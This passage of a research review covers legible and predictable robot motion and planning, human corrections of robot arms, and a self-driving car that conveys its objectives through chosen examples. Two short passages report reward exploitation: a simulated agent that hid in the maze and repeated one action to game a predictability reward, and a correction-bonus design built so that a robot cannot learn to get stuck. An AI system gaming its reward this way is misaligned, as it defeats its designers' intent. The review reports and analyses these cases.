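The probabilities come from a noisy-rationality model of how a user with each goal would steer. The weight λ sets how much clarity matters compared with progress. When λ is zero, the robot gives ordinary assistance.

Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two targets close together. Halfway through each attempt, the system paused and asked which target the robot had inferred. People were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, close to the 50% expected from guessing, 96% with λ at 5, and 99% with λ at 10. As with the cap on exaggeration, more clarity stopped helping at some point. Ratings of collaboration rose from 4.3 out of 10 with ordinary assistance to 7.0 with λ at 5, and stayed there with λ at 10, which some people found too assertive.

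Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced the effort they put into steering by 27% and raised their ratings of collaboration from 5.3 to 8.2. The reach took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), whereas the tea study had held time fixed. The extra time may well be worthwhile for someone who finds a joystick tiring. But the researchers didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. The user would see the mistake sooner, but would also have to steer against an arm pushing harder toward the wrong target.

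### People who correct a robot

Legible motion might also help supervisors, since they could see a mistake coming and step in before it happened. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they liked. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections, though it followed fixed plans. Those plans would succeed in 25% of attempts for some participants and 75% for others. The robot's motion was predictable, legible or deliberately illegible. When it was illegible, the arm set off towards holes it had no plan to visit. The two success rates and three kinds of motion gave six groups of ten people.

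The researchers expected legible motion to bring earlier and more accurate corrections, and found no evidence of either. Even illegible motion didn't measurably reduce accuracy. They acknowledge that with groups of ten, they could easily have missed a modest effect. But the task also gave legible motion little chance to help. In half of the planned failures, the arm was heading for a spot near the right hole, and the start of that reach looks almost the same as the start of a successful one. Supervisors also had no need to hurry. A late guess in the tea task delayed the person's own work, whereas a supervisor could wait until the arm was nearly there, when almost any path makes its destination clear.

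The robot's record made more difference, as these averages show.

| Measure, as published | Robot planned to succeed in 25% of attempts | Robot planned to succeed in 75% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Path still to travel at the first correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
| Path still to travel at the first correction, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |
| Planned successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
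| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Uncorrected attempts that were planned failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |

People corrected the better robot earlier than the poor one, and more often did so needlessly, although the researchers had predicted that people would trust it and correct it later. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. People may also have waited to correct the poor robot to save effort, since they corrected it about 47 times in 64 attempts and an arm already close to the holes needs only a short push. The statistical tests on timing treat some 1,950 corrections from only 60 people as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the small p-values suggest.

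The last two rows of the table can't both be right. The poor robot planned to fail in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, they left about five failures and at most 16 successes uncorrected. Roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts should then have been failures, but the published figure is 4.1%, and no distribution of the misses across participants could bring the average that low. The numbers fit if the labels of these two measures were swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the poor robot's failures, or about two each, and two failures among some 18 uncorrected attempts is 11%. Swapping the labels also makes the numbers fit for the better robot and for the appendix figures that leave out the early attempts.

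If the labels are swapped, one of the study's main conclusions is backwards. The researchers conclude that people withhold necessary corrections from an incompetent robot. With the labels corrected, people missed more of the competent robot's failures, 7.1% against 4.1%, as the researchers had originally predicted. The difference was no longer significant when they left out the first four attempts.

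This matters for a robot that treats silence as approval. The researchers advise trusting silence less when the robot is competent, but on the corrected reading, silence deserves less trust when the robot is poor. About one in nine of the poor robot's uncorrected attempts was a failure, compared with one in 36 for the better robot, mainly because the poor robot had many more failures for people to miss. A robot would learn the most false lessons from silence at the start of its training, when it fails most.

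Learning algorithms often also assume that people trade precision against physical effort, so a harder push means a more exact correction. The researchers report support for this, but the correlations in their six groups ranged from 0.01 to 0.18, so the force of a push is a very weak predictor of how exact the correction is.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

Most methods for learning from corrections use where the person moved the robot's arm. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) asked whether the moment the person stepped in is also informative. They used data from the same experiment but report 120 participants and 3,585 corrections, about twice as many as the earlier paper.

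They first trained a neural network to predict when a correction would come, given the robot's path and the goal the person had in mind. Bayes' rule then turns the prediction round, just as it turned paths into goals for the observer in the corridor:

P(goal | time of correction, path) ∝ P(time of correction | goal, path)

Suppose a robot arm carries a block past a red hole towards a blue one, and the supervisor grabs the arm just after it passes the red hole. Say that people who want the block in the red hole would step in at that moment 30% of the time, and people who want it in the blue hole would do so 5% of the time. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the grab raises the probability that the supervisor wants the red hole to 86%, before they push the arm anywhere.

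Wang and colleagues combined this with the position of the gripper when the person took hold of it and the direction of the first push. For corrections in the first 90% of the path, the combination located the goal better than timing alone or position and direction alone. When they included the last-moment corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse. Timing also didn't help once the robot knew where the person had let go, because people usually let go very near the goal. So timing is useful for a short while, before the person has finished the correction, when a robot could already start to help. Early corrections were rare in this experiment, with only 6.5% of the data coming from the first 70% of the path.

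The network's predictions also test the observer model from the earlier sections. Wang and colleagues compared the network with a version that used only noisy rationality, in which a correction becomes more likely as the robot wastes more distance. The full network used seven features of the motion, including direction, smoothness and legibility, and it predicted corrections better. Wasted distance was still one of the more useful features, but removing legibility did not clearly hurt the predictions.

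Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 of the same corrections to separate what the robot did before the person stepped in from what the person did afterwards. Their method turns each correction into a set of comparisons, assuming that the person liked each moment leading up to the correction a little less than the last, and preferred each step of the corrected path to the step the robot had planned. The comparisons from after the correction were better for finding the goal, and those from before it were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.18. A model that combined them did well at both, including for people whose data it had not trained on. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the method to change a robot's behavior.

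### Whose timing, and how good a correction?

When people step in to correct a robot depends partly on their experience with robots. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels and to redirect it once in each, when they thought it was in trouble. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with some experience of robots, who gave the robot time to free itself. The novices' help was also less useful, because the robot did not go on to cover significantly more ground than it did when left alone. Only five participants were experts, so the study is weak evidence about that group. But an early correction from a novice may reflect the novice's inexperience more than the robot's mistake.

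Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a robot that was learning three simulated tasks. They trained a separate reference system to estimate the robot's chance of success from every situation. The quality of the robot's latest action barely distinguished the moments when people stepped in from the moments when they didn't. Progress over a longer stretch did distinguish them, because people stepped in after the chance of success had stopped rising or begun to fall. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that the decision to step in depends on the path so far and not just on the current moment. A robot that attributes a correction only to its last action will therefore often misidentify the cause.

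People's corrections were worse than their full demonstrations, and often no better than what the robot would eventually learn to do. Sometimes the person was guiding the robot towards a different solution from the one it was learning, such as gripping an object from the left instead of the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a hint about what to try. The robot gets a small bonus for the actions a person showed it, on top of the reward for completing the task, and the bonus shrinks automatically as people step in less often. In their tests, this raised success rates by 10 to 50% over competing methods.

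A learning robot normally values an action partly for what it leads to, so credit for a good outcome spreads back to the steps before it. If the bonus spread back in this way, the robot would learn to get stuck, because a person would then step in and the robot would receive the bonus. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two estimates of value. The first guides the robot's choices and includes the bonus for the corrected action. The second is based only on the task, and the first uses it to value everything that happens after that action.

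## A robot whose partner must guess the order of its tasks

Suppose a robot is clearing five plates from a table, and the person helping it knows that all five have to go. If the person wants to wipe each place as soon as it is free, they need to know the order in which the robot will take the plates. A legibility score can't help with this, because the person already knows the robot's goal.

Fisac and colleagues defined t-predictability for tasks like this. A plan is a list of actions, a₁ to a_T, that starts from a situation S and achieves a goal G. Its t-predictability is the probability that an observer who knows S and G, and has watched the first t actions, correctly infers all the others:

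P_t(plan) = P(a_{t+1}, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, a_t)

A t-predictable planner looks at every plan that achieves the goal and picks the one with the highest P_t.

To calculate P_t, the planner assumes an observer who expects noisy rationality. Costs add up over the steps of a plan, so the cost of the steps already taken cancels out, and only the cost of finishing remains:

P_t(plan) = exp(−β × cost of the planned completion) ÷ Σ exp(−β × cost of each possible completion)

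The sum covers every possible completion of the task from the point the robot has reached. A plan scores well if its completion has a much lower cost than all the others. If two completions have nearly the same cost, the observer can only guess between them.

When t is zero, the observer must infer the whole plan without seeing any of it. The sum is then the same for every plan, so the robot chooses the most efficient one, and t-predictability becomes ordinary predictability.

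### A costlier first step that gives away the rest

Suppose the robot can start with step A or step B, and each leaves three ways to finish. Take β = 1.

| First step | Cost of the step | Costs of the possible completions | Total cost of the best plan | Chance of guessing that plan before any step | Chance of guessing the rest after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10, 10.2, 12 | 11 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
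| B | 1.5 | 10.5, 14, 15 | 12 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

After step A, the two lowest-cost completions differ in cost by only 0.2. In order of increasing cost, the three completions have relative weights of 1, 0.82 and 0.14, so the first has 1 ÷ 1.96, or about 0.51, of the total weight. After step B, the two lowest costs differ by 3.5. The weights are 1, 0.03 and 0.01, so the first completion's share is about 0.96.

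An efficient planner starts with A. A 1-predictable planner starts with B, which raises the plan's cost by one unit, or 9%. Few observers would expect B first, but almost all should know what comes after it. The probability of a wrong guess is 0.49 after A and 0.04 after B, so B is the better choice if each wrong guess adds more than about 2.2 units to the team's cost.

The planner chooses the beginning and end of the plan together. A robot that has to clear a table can change the order of its tasks, whereas an arm that has to fetch a particular bottle can't make its task easier by fetching another one. Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts at target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the robot could visit 1, 2 and 3 in several orders with routes of similar length. If it starts at target 1 instead, people can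 predict with high probability that it will go on to 2, 3, 4 and 5. A planner that kept the ending of the shortest route and searched only for a more informative beginning would not find this plan.

The same idea applies to a single movement towards a known destination. If a robot can get there through a wide passage or a narrow one, a t-predictable planner chooses the narrow one. Any departure from the best path through the narrow passage carries a large penalty, so an observer can predict the robot's path almost exactly.

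Under another definition, from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a plan's opening is more predictable when it leaves fewer possible completions in the observer's mental model. A and B each leave three, so they are equally predictable by this measure. B is easier to read because of the gap in cost between its best completion and the alternatives.

### Leaving out the expensive completions

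The sum in the formula becomes hard to compute as tasks get longer. Five remaining targets can be ordered in 120 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Since completions with higher costs add exponentially less to the sum, Fisac and colleagues propose adding up only the few with the lowest costs. To find these without listing every order, a search algorithm splits the possible orders into groups and calculates a minimum cost for each group. If that minimum is higher than the cost of the best completions found so far, the algorithm discards the whole group.

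Leaving out completions always makes a plan look more predictable than it is. Counting only the two most efficient completions raises A's score from 0.51 to 0.55 and B's from 0.96 to 0.97, so B still scores higher. Fisac and colleagues compared the exact and approximate methods on 270 random layouts. Both methods produced the same plan in 242 layouts when t was 1, and in 263 when t was 2. Where the plans differed, the approximate method's plan still had 99% of the best possible t-predictability on average, and 89.5% in the worst case.

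These problems, however, were small enough for a computer to check every order. In a long task, many unlikely completions could together make the approximation inaccurate. If a thousand completions each had a cost 5 units higher than the best one, their combined weight in the sum would be 6.7 times that of the best one. The chance of a correct guess would then be 0.13, while the approximation would put it near 1. Fisac and colleagues expect the number of remaining steps to stay small in practice, because people can't reason about long sequences.

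### Guessing a robot's route online

In an online study, participants watched a robot visit five or six targets and predicted its route. They first practised by steering a cartoon figure along what they thought was the quickest route. Then they saw three robots, which used the 0-predictable (efficient), 1-predictable and 2-predictable planners. Some participants predicted the whole route before the robot moved, some saw it reach one target first, and some saw it reach two. Fisac and colleagues recruited 242 people and analysed the answers of the 200 who passed the attention checks.

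The model predicted well which routes people would find easy. Across the layouts and conditions, its probability of a correct guess correlated at 0.87 with the share of people who guessed right. Fisac and colleagues had fixed β at 1 beforehand, and they take the correlation as support for the model. The correlation shows that the model ranks routes correctly, but the probabilities themselves could still be too high or too low throughout.

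People's predictions were closest to the robot's actual route when the planner's t matched the number of moves they had seen. The efficient robot was the easiest to predict for people who had seen no moves, and the 1-predictable robot was the easiest for people who had seen one. For people who had seen two, the 2-predictable robot was the easiest to predict, but not significantly easier than the 1-predictable robot. People also did not predict the efficient robot significantly better after two moves than after one.

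The researchers chose the 15 layouts to favour a clear result. They kept only those where the three planners took different routes, then picked the ones where the model predicted the largest gains. The study is good evidence that people can use the information in a well-chosen opening, but it can't show how often ordinary tasks allow one.

The 2-predictable robot also annoyed people. It gives up efficiency in its first two moves to make the later ones clear, and people who had to predict those first two moves found them senseless. One wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." Even those who had seen both moves, and so got the full benefit, didn't clearly prefer it to the 1-predictable robot, and some called it misleading. But some people also compared the efficient robot to "a dysfunctional computer" after watching it make a move or two and failing to guess the rest.

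### Jamming sensors for a robot

In the second study, 14 people worked with a real wheeled robot. It drove to five power sources, projected on the floor as circles, and switched them off one by one. From the third source onwards, it would set off an alarm unless the participant had already jammed the sensor there by using a smartphone to steer a small toy robot into the circle. Participants therefore had to work out where the wheeled robot was going and get the toy there first.

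Everyone did four rounds with an efficient robot and four with a 1-predictable one. Fisac and colleagues left out the 2-predictable planner after its mixed reception online. This time they included layouts where people online had done better, worse or equally well with the efficient planner.

People completed significantly more rounds with the 1-predictable robot (p < 0.001) and more often jammed the sensors in the right order. Twelve of the 14 participants preferred working with it. In the tea study, earlier guesses did little to shorten the finishing time, but here a wrong guess could end the round, so better guesses led directly to more completed rounds. The study measured success but not time, so it doesn't show how much time the longer routes added. Only the toy travelled, so a person who misjudged the route was never in the robot's way.

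### Who chooses t?

The game's rules largely determined t, because the participant had to act at the third source. Choosing t is harder in a kitchen, where one person may watch the robot from the start and another may look up halfway through. Fisac and colleagues call the choice of t, or of a combination of several values, a main remaining challenge, and they suspect that a weighted combination would work best.

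The formula gives another reason to combine values of t. The cost of the first t steps cancels out, so the cost of the first step has no effect on a 1-predictable planner's choice. If step B cost 100 instead of 1.5, the plan that starts with it would still score 0.96. Including t = 0 brings the cost back. If the planner averages the chance of a correct guess before any step and after the first one, the plan that starts with B scores 0.56 in the example and the plan that starts with A scores 0.47. If step B cost 4.5, the plan that starts with A would score higher, by 0.51 to 0.48. The weights in the average then serve the same purpose as the cap on a legible arm's path, and somebody still has to choose them.

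B's advantage also depends on β and is large only at intermediate values. At β = 0.1, the observer expects so little efficiency that the chance of a correct guess is only 0.43 for B and 0.36 for A. At β = 10, even the small difference between A's two best completions is informative, and A's chance rises to 0.88. Fisac and colleagues expect β to fall as tasks get harder and suggest estimating it from people's answers.

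*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) does not use t. Following *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (2024), it assumes that at every step the observer tries to predict only the robot's next action or next position. The robot loses a point whenever the observer's best guess would be wrong. This suits tasks where actions can fail, because an observer can't reliably predict a whole sequence when a step in it may fail.

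Rewarding predictability alone can also produce strange behaviour. In one test, a simulated agent had to cross a maze in which the observer could see only three cells. The agent went to a hidden cell and chose "down" for ever. The observer thought it was somewhere else and kept correctly predicting "down". Adding a small penalty for each move was enough to make the agent go to its goal. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics Through Entropy Rate Minimization* also balances predictability against the task, by training an agent on its ordinary reward minus a penalty for the average uncertainty about its next step.

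### When the goal is unknown and actions can fail

Often the person doesn't know the goal either. Legible motion deals with this for a single reach, but a delivery robot or a self-driving car makes a series of decisions, and some of its actions won't have the intended result. Planners describe such tasks as Markov decision processes, which consist of the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each outcome, and the rewards. A solution, called a policy, gives an action for every state. The value Q_θ(s, a) is the total reward a robot with goal θ can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards.

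Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, make the observer's belief part of the state. The observer expects a robot with goal θ to choose action a with probability proportional to exp(β × Q_θ(s, a)), which is noisy rationality applied to one action at a time. After each action, the observer updates the belief with Bayes' rule, using the likelihood of both the action and its outcome under each goal.

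The robot's reward at each step is higher the closer the observer's belief is to certainty about the true goal. The state has to include this belief because the best action depends on it. For example, the robot has less reason to keep signalling once the observer has understood the goal.

In one example, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell ARMS, but an observer thinks it might be spelling RAMS. The efficient first move is to take the S off the stack, but this fits both words, so it doesn't show which one the robot is spelling. The most legible policy first puts the R on the A, which makes RAMS harder to build. An exaggerated reach likewise makes the wrong goal a worse explanation of the robot's movement.

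As with the arm, legibility needs a limit. Miura and Zilberstein point out that the most legible policy can be arbitrarily bad at the task. A car can accelerate towards a junction to show an oncoming driver that it won't yield, but if it is optimizing only for legibility, it may not stop when the car ahead slows down. They therefore allow only actions whose expected reward is within a margin δ of the best action's. This is easier to compute than a limit on the whole plan, but the losses can add up, so with δ at 0.5, a robot could lose as much as 5 units over ten steps.

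### A faster way to compute legible policies

Including the belief makes planning slow. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, and what the robot did earlier affects the value of what it does now. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I’m doing*, avoid this by giving every action a fixed legibility score that ignores the robot's history:

score(s, a) = exp(β × Q_true(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q_θ(s, a)), summed over all possible goals θ

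The robot then maximises the total score with standard methods.

In tests on simulated mazes with a two-hour limit, their method solved every problem. The method that tracks beliefs failed on 40–60% of problems in most tests, but only 4–13% on mazes with at most 100 states. The two methods' plans were about equally legible where the researchers compared them, but that comparison left out the problems that had taken longest to solve, so it gives little evidence about the hardest ones.

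The score roughly approximates what an observer would conclude. Suppose a robot in a corridor is two steps from a red door on one side and five steps from its real goal, a blue door, on the other. Each step costs 1, and β is 1. If the robot steps towards the blue door, a noisy-rationality observer with no prior preference would assign a probability of 0.88 to the blue door being the goal. The formula gives only 0.27, because it also gives the red door a higher weight for being closer. It still ranks a step towards the blue door far above a step towards the red one, which may be why the policies work.

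Legible behaviour does seem to help people guess a robot's goal. Faria and colleagues showed 150 people videos of a robot heading for one of six coloured areas in a maze. Each person watched ten videos, stopping each one to guess when they felt sure. People who watched the legible robot were right 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the efficient one. They also took 15.67 seconds on average instead of 18.22, but a wrong answer was counted as taking the full length of the video, so part of that difference reflects their higher accuracy. The statistical test for accuracy seems to treat all 1,500 or so answers as independent, which overstates the certainty, but a gap of 15 percentage points is large. *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021) had already reported initial evidence that people interpret legible behaviour better when actions can fail.

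### An observer who sees only part of the route

Both methods assume that the observer sees everything the robot does. Lepers and colleagues drop this assumption, so their agent must account for where it will be visible. In one maze, the agent took a longer route with more visible cells when the observer had an even chance of noticing it each time it was in one. The agent took the shorter route when the observer was certain to notice it.

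In another maze, the observer could see only one row. The agent went to the cell in that row that best indicated its goal, then stepped out of view and back several times before moving on. Each appearance and disappearance made the modelled observer more confident. The agent didn't do this when the rest of its route was short, because the observer then had little time left to be uncertain. A real observer might well conclude that the robot was stuck, which is the "something else" hypothesis again.

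### Legible plans from ordinary planners

Many robots use general-purpose planning software, which takes a description of the available actions and finds a sequence that reaches the goal. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, show how to get legible plans from such software without rewriting it. Persiani's doctoral thesis, *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions* (2022), lists the paper as accepted at a 2021 workshop, so the work is older than its 2026 date.

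The method uses a planner to generate many different plans that reach the true goal, up to 200 in the tests. It calculates each plan's legibility after every step, averages the results, subtracts a penalty γ for each unit of the plan's length, and keeps the plan with the highest total. It may miss the most legible plan because it considers only those the planner finds.

The observer model uses a ratio of plan costs, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's uses a difference. For each possible goal, it divides the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. Two wasted steps give a ratio of 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83, if the goal is ten steps away, and 100 ÷ 102, or 0.98, if it is a hundred steps away. The same detour is therefore weaker evidence about the goal when the task is long.

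The robot bases these calculations on its estimate of the observer's map, which may differ from its own. In one example, a scout robot searches a building while a commander follows its position on a screen. The robot has detected obstacles that the commander doesn't know about. Its most legible route crosses some of them because the easier route would look to the commander like a trip to another room.

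Persiani and Hellström tried the method on nine standard planning problems, with ten versions of each and four possible goals. The table shows results for five of the problems when the observer sees every action. Each figure is a multiple of the corresponding figure for the shortest plan.

| Planning problem | Legibility, no penalty for length | Plan length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Plan length, γ = 0.01 |
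|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Persiani and Hellström write that longer plans could always be more legible, but in intrusion detection they were not when the observer saw everything. In blocks world and logistics, the planner found loops of actions that could raise the score indefinitely, like the agent that kept stepping in and out of view. A small penalty removed most of the unnecessary actions in logistics but left the blocks-world plans two and a half times as long as necessary. At γ = 0.1, the plans were almost as short as possible but hardly more legible than the shortest ones. The right penalty evidently depends on the task. No people took part, so the legibility figures reflect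 only what the observer model would conclude.

### Teams with a legible leader

A robot can also act legibly to convey the order of its tasks, one at a time. In Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, a simulated leader knows the order in which a team of two must collect six food items, but a simulated follower does not. Neither can pick up an item alone, so the follower has to infer each target and go there. The leader follows either an efficient policy or a legible one based on the fixed score for each action. To train a legible leader, the researchers first train the whole team to be efficient, then hold the follower's behaviour constant while the leader learns to maximise its legibility score.

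They ran 250 simulations with each kind of leader on each of seven grids, from 5×5 to 20×20. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps than the other teams on five of the grids, and in about the same number on the 5×5 and 8×8 grids. Their followers also identified each item half a step to a full step sooner on grids up to 8×8, and roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner on the larger ones. The paper calls this difference significant on every grid, but it gives p = 0.08 for the smallest. A larger grid gives the leader more room to choose a route that points to only one item.

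The pattern reversed when the targets could run away. Two hunters had to catch seven prey in a set order. On a 10×10 grid, the team needed about 90 steps with a legible leader and 113 with an efficient one. On larger grids, the type of leader made no difference to the team's speed, although on the 15×15 grid the follower worked out the next target sooner with a legible leader. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader that takes time to signal gives the prey time to cluster together, and propose that the leader switch to efficient behaviour when this starts to happen.

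*Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents another framework for teams. Faria and colleagues say that it assumes every member acts legibly, whereas their own framework needs only the leader to do so.

The followers in the food and hunting simulations were programs that inferred goals with Bayes' rule, so they were well suited to reading this leader. Making a robot's plans legible to a group of people may be harder. In earlier work that Faria and colleagues describe, a robot served water to three people at once, and some of its legible movements misled people watching from a different angle. A later planner took all three viewpoints into account, and online viewers predicted the robot's target better.

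The simulated leader also had less freedom than Fisac and colleagues' robot. The researchers fixed the order of the items in advance, so the leader could only choose how to approach each one. If a team can collect the items in any order, the leader could also pick an order that the follower can guess after the first item.

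## A self-driving car that shows what it values

A passenger who has typed a destination into a self-driving car may still not know whether it will squeeze in front of a lorry to reach its exit or brake hard and merge behind. That depends on how the car trades off safety against speed, as does its behaviour in traffic she has never seen it handle. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to convey such trade-offs through a few well-chosen examples of a car's driving.

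They write the car's objective as a weighted sum of features:

reward(path) = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …

The features measure how close the car comes to another car, how much it accelerates, turns and departs from its initial speed, and how far it is from its goal. The weights, θ, determine how much each feature counts toward the reward. The car always takes the path with the highest reward, so a passenger with even a rough sense of the weights could predict what it will do in a new situation.

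Unlike a legible arm, this car moves exactly as it always would, and an algorithm chooses the situations in which people watch it. The car gives up no efficiency, so the method needs no cap on exaggeration. However, people must have a training session before the first ride, probably in a simulator, because nobody can arrange the chosen situations in real traffic.

### Why an empty lane is uninformative

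Suppose a car has to move into the right-hand lane while another car is alongside. Its reward is −(w × closeness + delay), where w is 1 for a hurried car and 4 for a cautious one.

| Way of merging | Closeness | Delay | Cost to the hurried car | Cost to the cautious car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the other car | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Behind the other car | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |

The hurried car merges ahead and the cautious car merges behind. If the passenger knows that the car is one of these two types and always takes its best path, she can tell which type it is from a single merge. If she instead expects the car to be only noisily rational, with β = 1, and initially considers the two types equally likely, seeing it merge ahead makes her 95% sure that it is the hurried one.

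When the lane is empty, closeness is zero whatever the car does, so the term containing w disappears. Both cars then have the same costs and merge in the same way. The passenger therefore can't learn anything about w from these merges, however many they watch.

Huang and colleagues simulated 21,216 situations in which a self-driving car shared a three-lane motorway with one other car. In 14,144 of them, or two thirds, the self-driving car could reach its goal without interacting with the other one (Huang, 2019, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, doctoral thesis). In the rest, it had to merge beside the other car, deal with a slower car in front, or deal with a tailgater. Each case allows two strategies. For example, the self-driving car can overtake a slower car or stay behind it.

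To choose examples, the algorithm models the passenger's belief with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | paths) ∝ P(θ) × P(path₁ | θ) × P(path₂ | θ) × …

It first picks the situation whose best path most increases her belief in the true weights. It then keeps adding the next most useful situation until it has ten examples or no further example helps. The choice depends on P(path | θ), which is how likely she thinks a car with weights θ is to take that path.

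### Exact and approximate observers

An exact observer rejects every set of weights for which the observed path is not the best one. The researchers gave their algorithm 1,000 candidate sets. It found a situation in which every wrong set led to a path at least slightly different from the one produced by the true weights, so it chose that single example and stopped. In a real merge, a car with w = 1.1 might leave a few centimetres more room than a car with w = 1, a difference that an exact observer would notice but a passenger would not.

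Huang and colleagues therefore tried two kinds of approximate observer. With hard elimination, the observer rejects a candidate only if its best path differs from the observed path by more than a threshold, τ. With gradual reweighting, the observer multiplies the candidate's probability by exp(−λ × difference), so it never rules out a candidate completely.

They also measured the difference between paths in three ways:

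- **By reward:** how much worse the observed path is than the candidate's own best path, judged by the candidate's weights.
- **By path:** the average distance between the car's positions on the two paths.
- **By strategy:** zero if both paths follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead, and infinite if they don't.

With the strategy measure, elimination and reweighting give the same result, which leaves five different models.

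Comparing rewards can lead to a different conclusion than comparing paths. Suppose the passenger has seen the car merge ahead and is considering whether w might be 2.2. A car with that weight would merge behind, at a cost of 4.1, but merging ahead would have a cost of 4.4. These costs are close enough that a passenger who compares rewards would find it hard to rule out 2.2, while one who compares paths can easily reject it, because that car would have ended up behind the other one.

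Gradual reweighting by reward gives the same formula as noisy rationality, but here the passenger's judgement is imprecise rather than the car's driving.

### Testing the examples on people

The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched the examples chosen under one of the models. They then saw six new situations, with four possible paths in each, and picked the path that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the rating counted as positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong.

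People learned most from examples chosen by path and least from examples chosen by reward, though the choice of measure had only a marginally significant effect (p = 0.07). Elimination and reweighting did about equally well, and the number of examples made no difference (r = 0.03). The best model combined path distance with hard elimination, and the researchers used it in their later comparisons.

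| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Best approximate model against exact inference | 0.025 |
| Best approximate model against random examples | 0.23 |
| Random examples covering every strategy, against random examples | 0.159 |
| Best approximate model covering every strategy, against random examples | 0.049 |

The first result weakly supports the idea that a robot should allow for people's imprecision. The researchers picked the best of five models after seeing the scores, and correcting for five comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.125. The exact model's single example also showed only one strategy, so people may have done better with the approximate model because they saw more of what the car could do.

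The random examples represented what a passenger would see just by riding along. Twenty-eight people watched eight of them. To avoid an unusually good or bad set, the researchers ranked 1,000 random sequences by how well they would teach an exact observer and used the median one. But they also report that an exact observer learned the weights perfectly even from a random sequence. Many of the 1,000 may therefore have tied, so the one sequence the comparison depends on may not be typical.

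### One-sided examples

People predicted a strategy well if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, people who had only seen the car merge ahead tended to think it would always merge ahead.

The researchers counted the examples that showed the strategy in question, and made the count negative when people had seen only its opposite. The count had a correlation of 0.83 with people's scores, but the researchers devised it after looking at the same data.

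They then changed the algorithm so that, once further examples would barely improve the modelled belief, it added examples of any strategies it had not yet shown. They tested the new version on 53 more people, along with random examples that covered every strategy. Covering every strategy seemed to help in general, but the evidence is weak. The paper gives p = 0.07, while the test statistic beside it implies about 0.18.

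Only the examples chosen by the best model with coverage significantly outperformed the original random examples, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses. They also report no direct comparison between the two sets of examples that covered every strategy. It is therefore uncertain how much modeling the observer helps once people have seen every strategy.

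### Do people infer a reward at all?

The researchers concluded that reward inference alone can't explain how people generalise from examples. A person who has worked out the car's weights should be able to predict that it will brake when the gap is tight, even if she has only seen it merge ahead.

But one-sided examples can also mislead someone who does infer a reward. Suppose a passenger thinks w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, and can tell only whether the car merges ahead or behind. In a tighter gap, where merging ahead has a closeness of 4, the car merges ahead only if w is below 0.86, so the passenger starts out 79% sure that the car will merge behind.

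She then sees the car merge ahead in the original, wider gap, which shows that w is below 2. Her confidence that it will merge behind in the tight gap falls to 57%. The hurried car does merge behind there, so a truthful example has made her prediction worse, although she reasoned correctly. If she also saw the car merge in the tight gap, she would know that w is between 0.86 and 2. Her need for both examples is consistent with her inferring a reward.

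Huang tested the alternative more directly in her thesis by comparing people's confidence ratings with three kinds of prediction. Predictions from the five reward-inference models correlated with the ratings at 0.34 to 0.40. Predictions based on the assumption that people compare a new situation with similar ones they remember correlated at 0.40. The third kind combined the two, treating a path as expected only if both reward inference and memory supported it, and correlated at 0.40 to 0.61, depending on the reward model.

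This suggests that people use both, although Huang tested the combination on the answers that had inspired it. Even with a correlation of 0.61, the combination accounts for only 37% of the variation. In *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (2019), the journal version of the first paper, Huang, Held and colleagues also conclude that their original models don't fully capture how people extrapolate.

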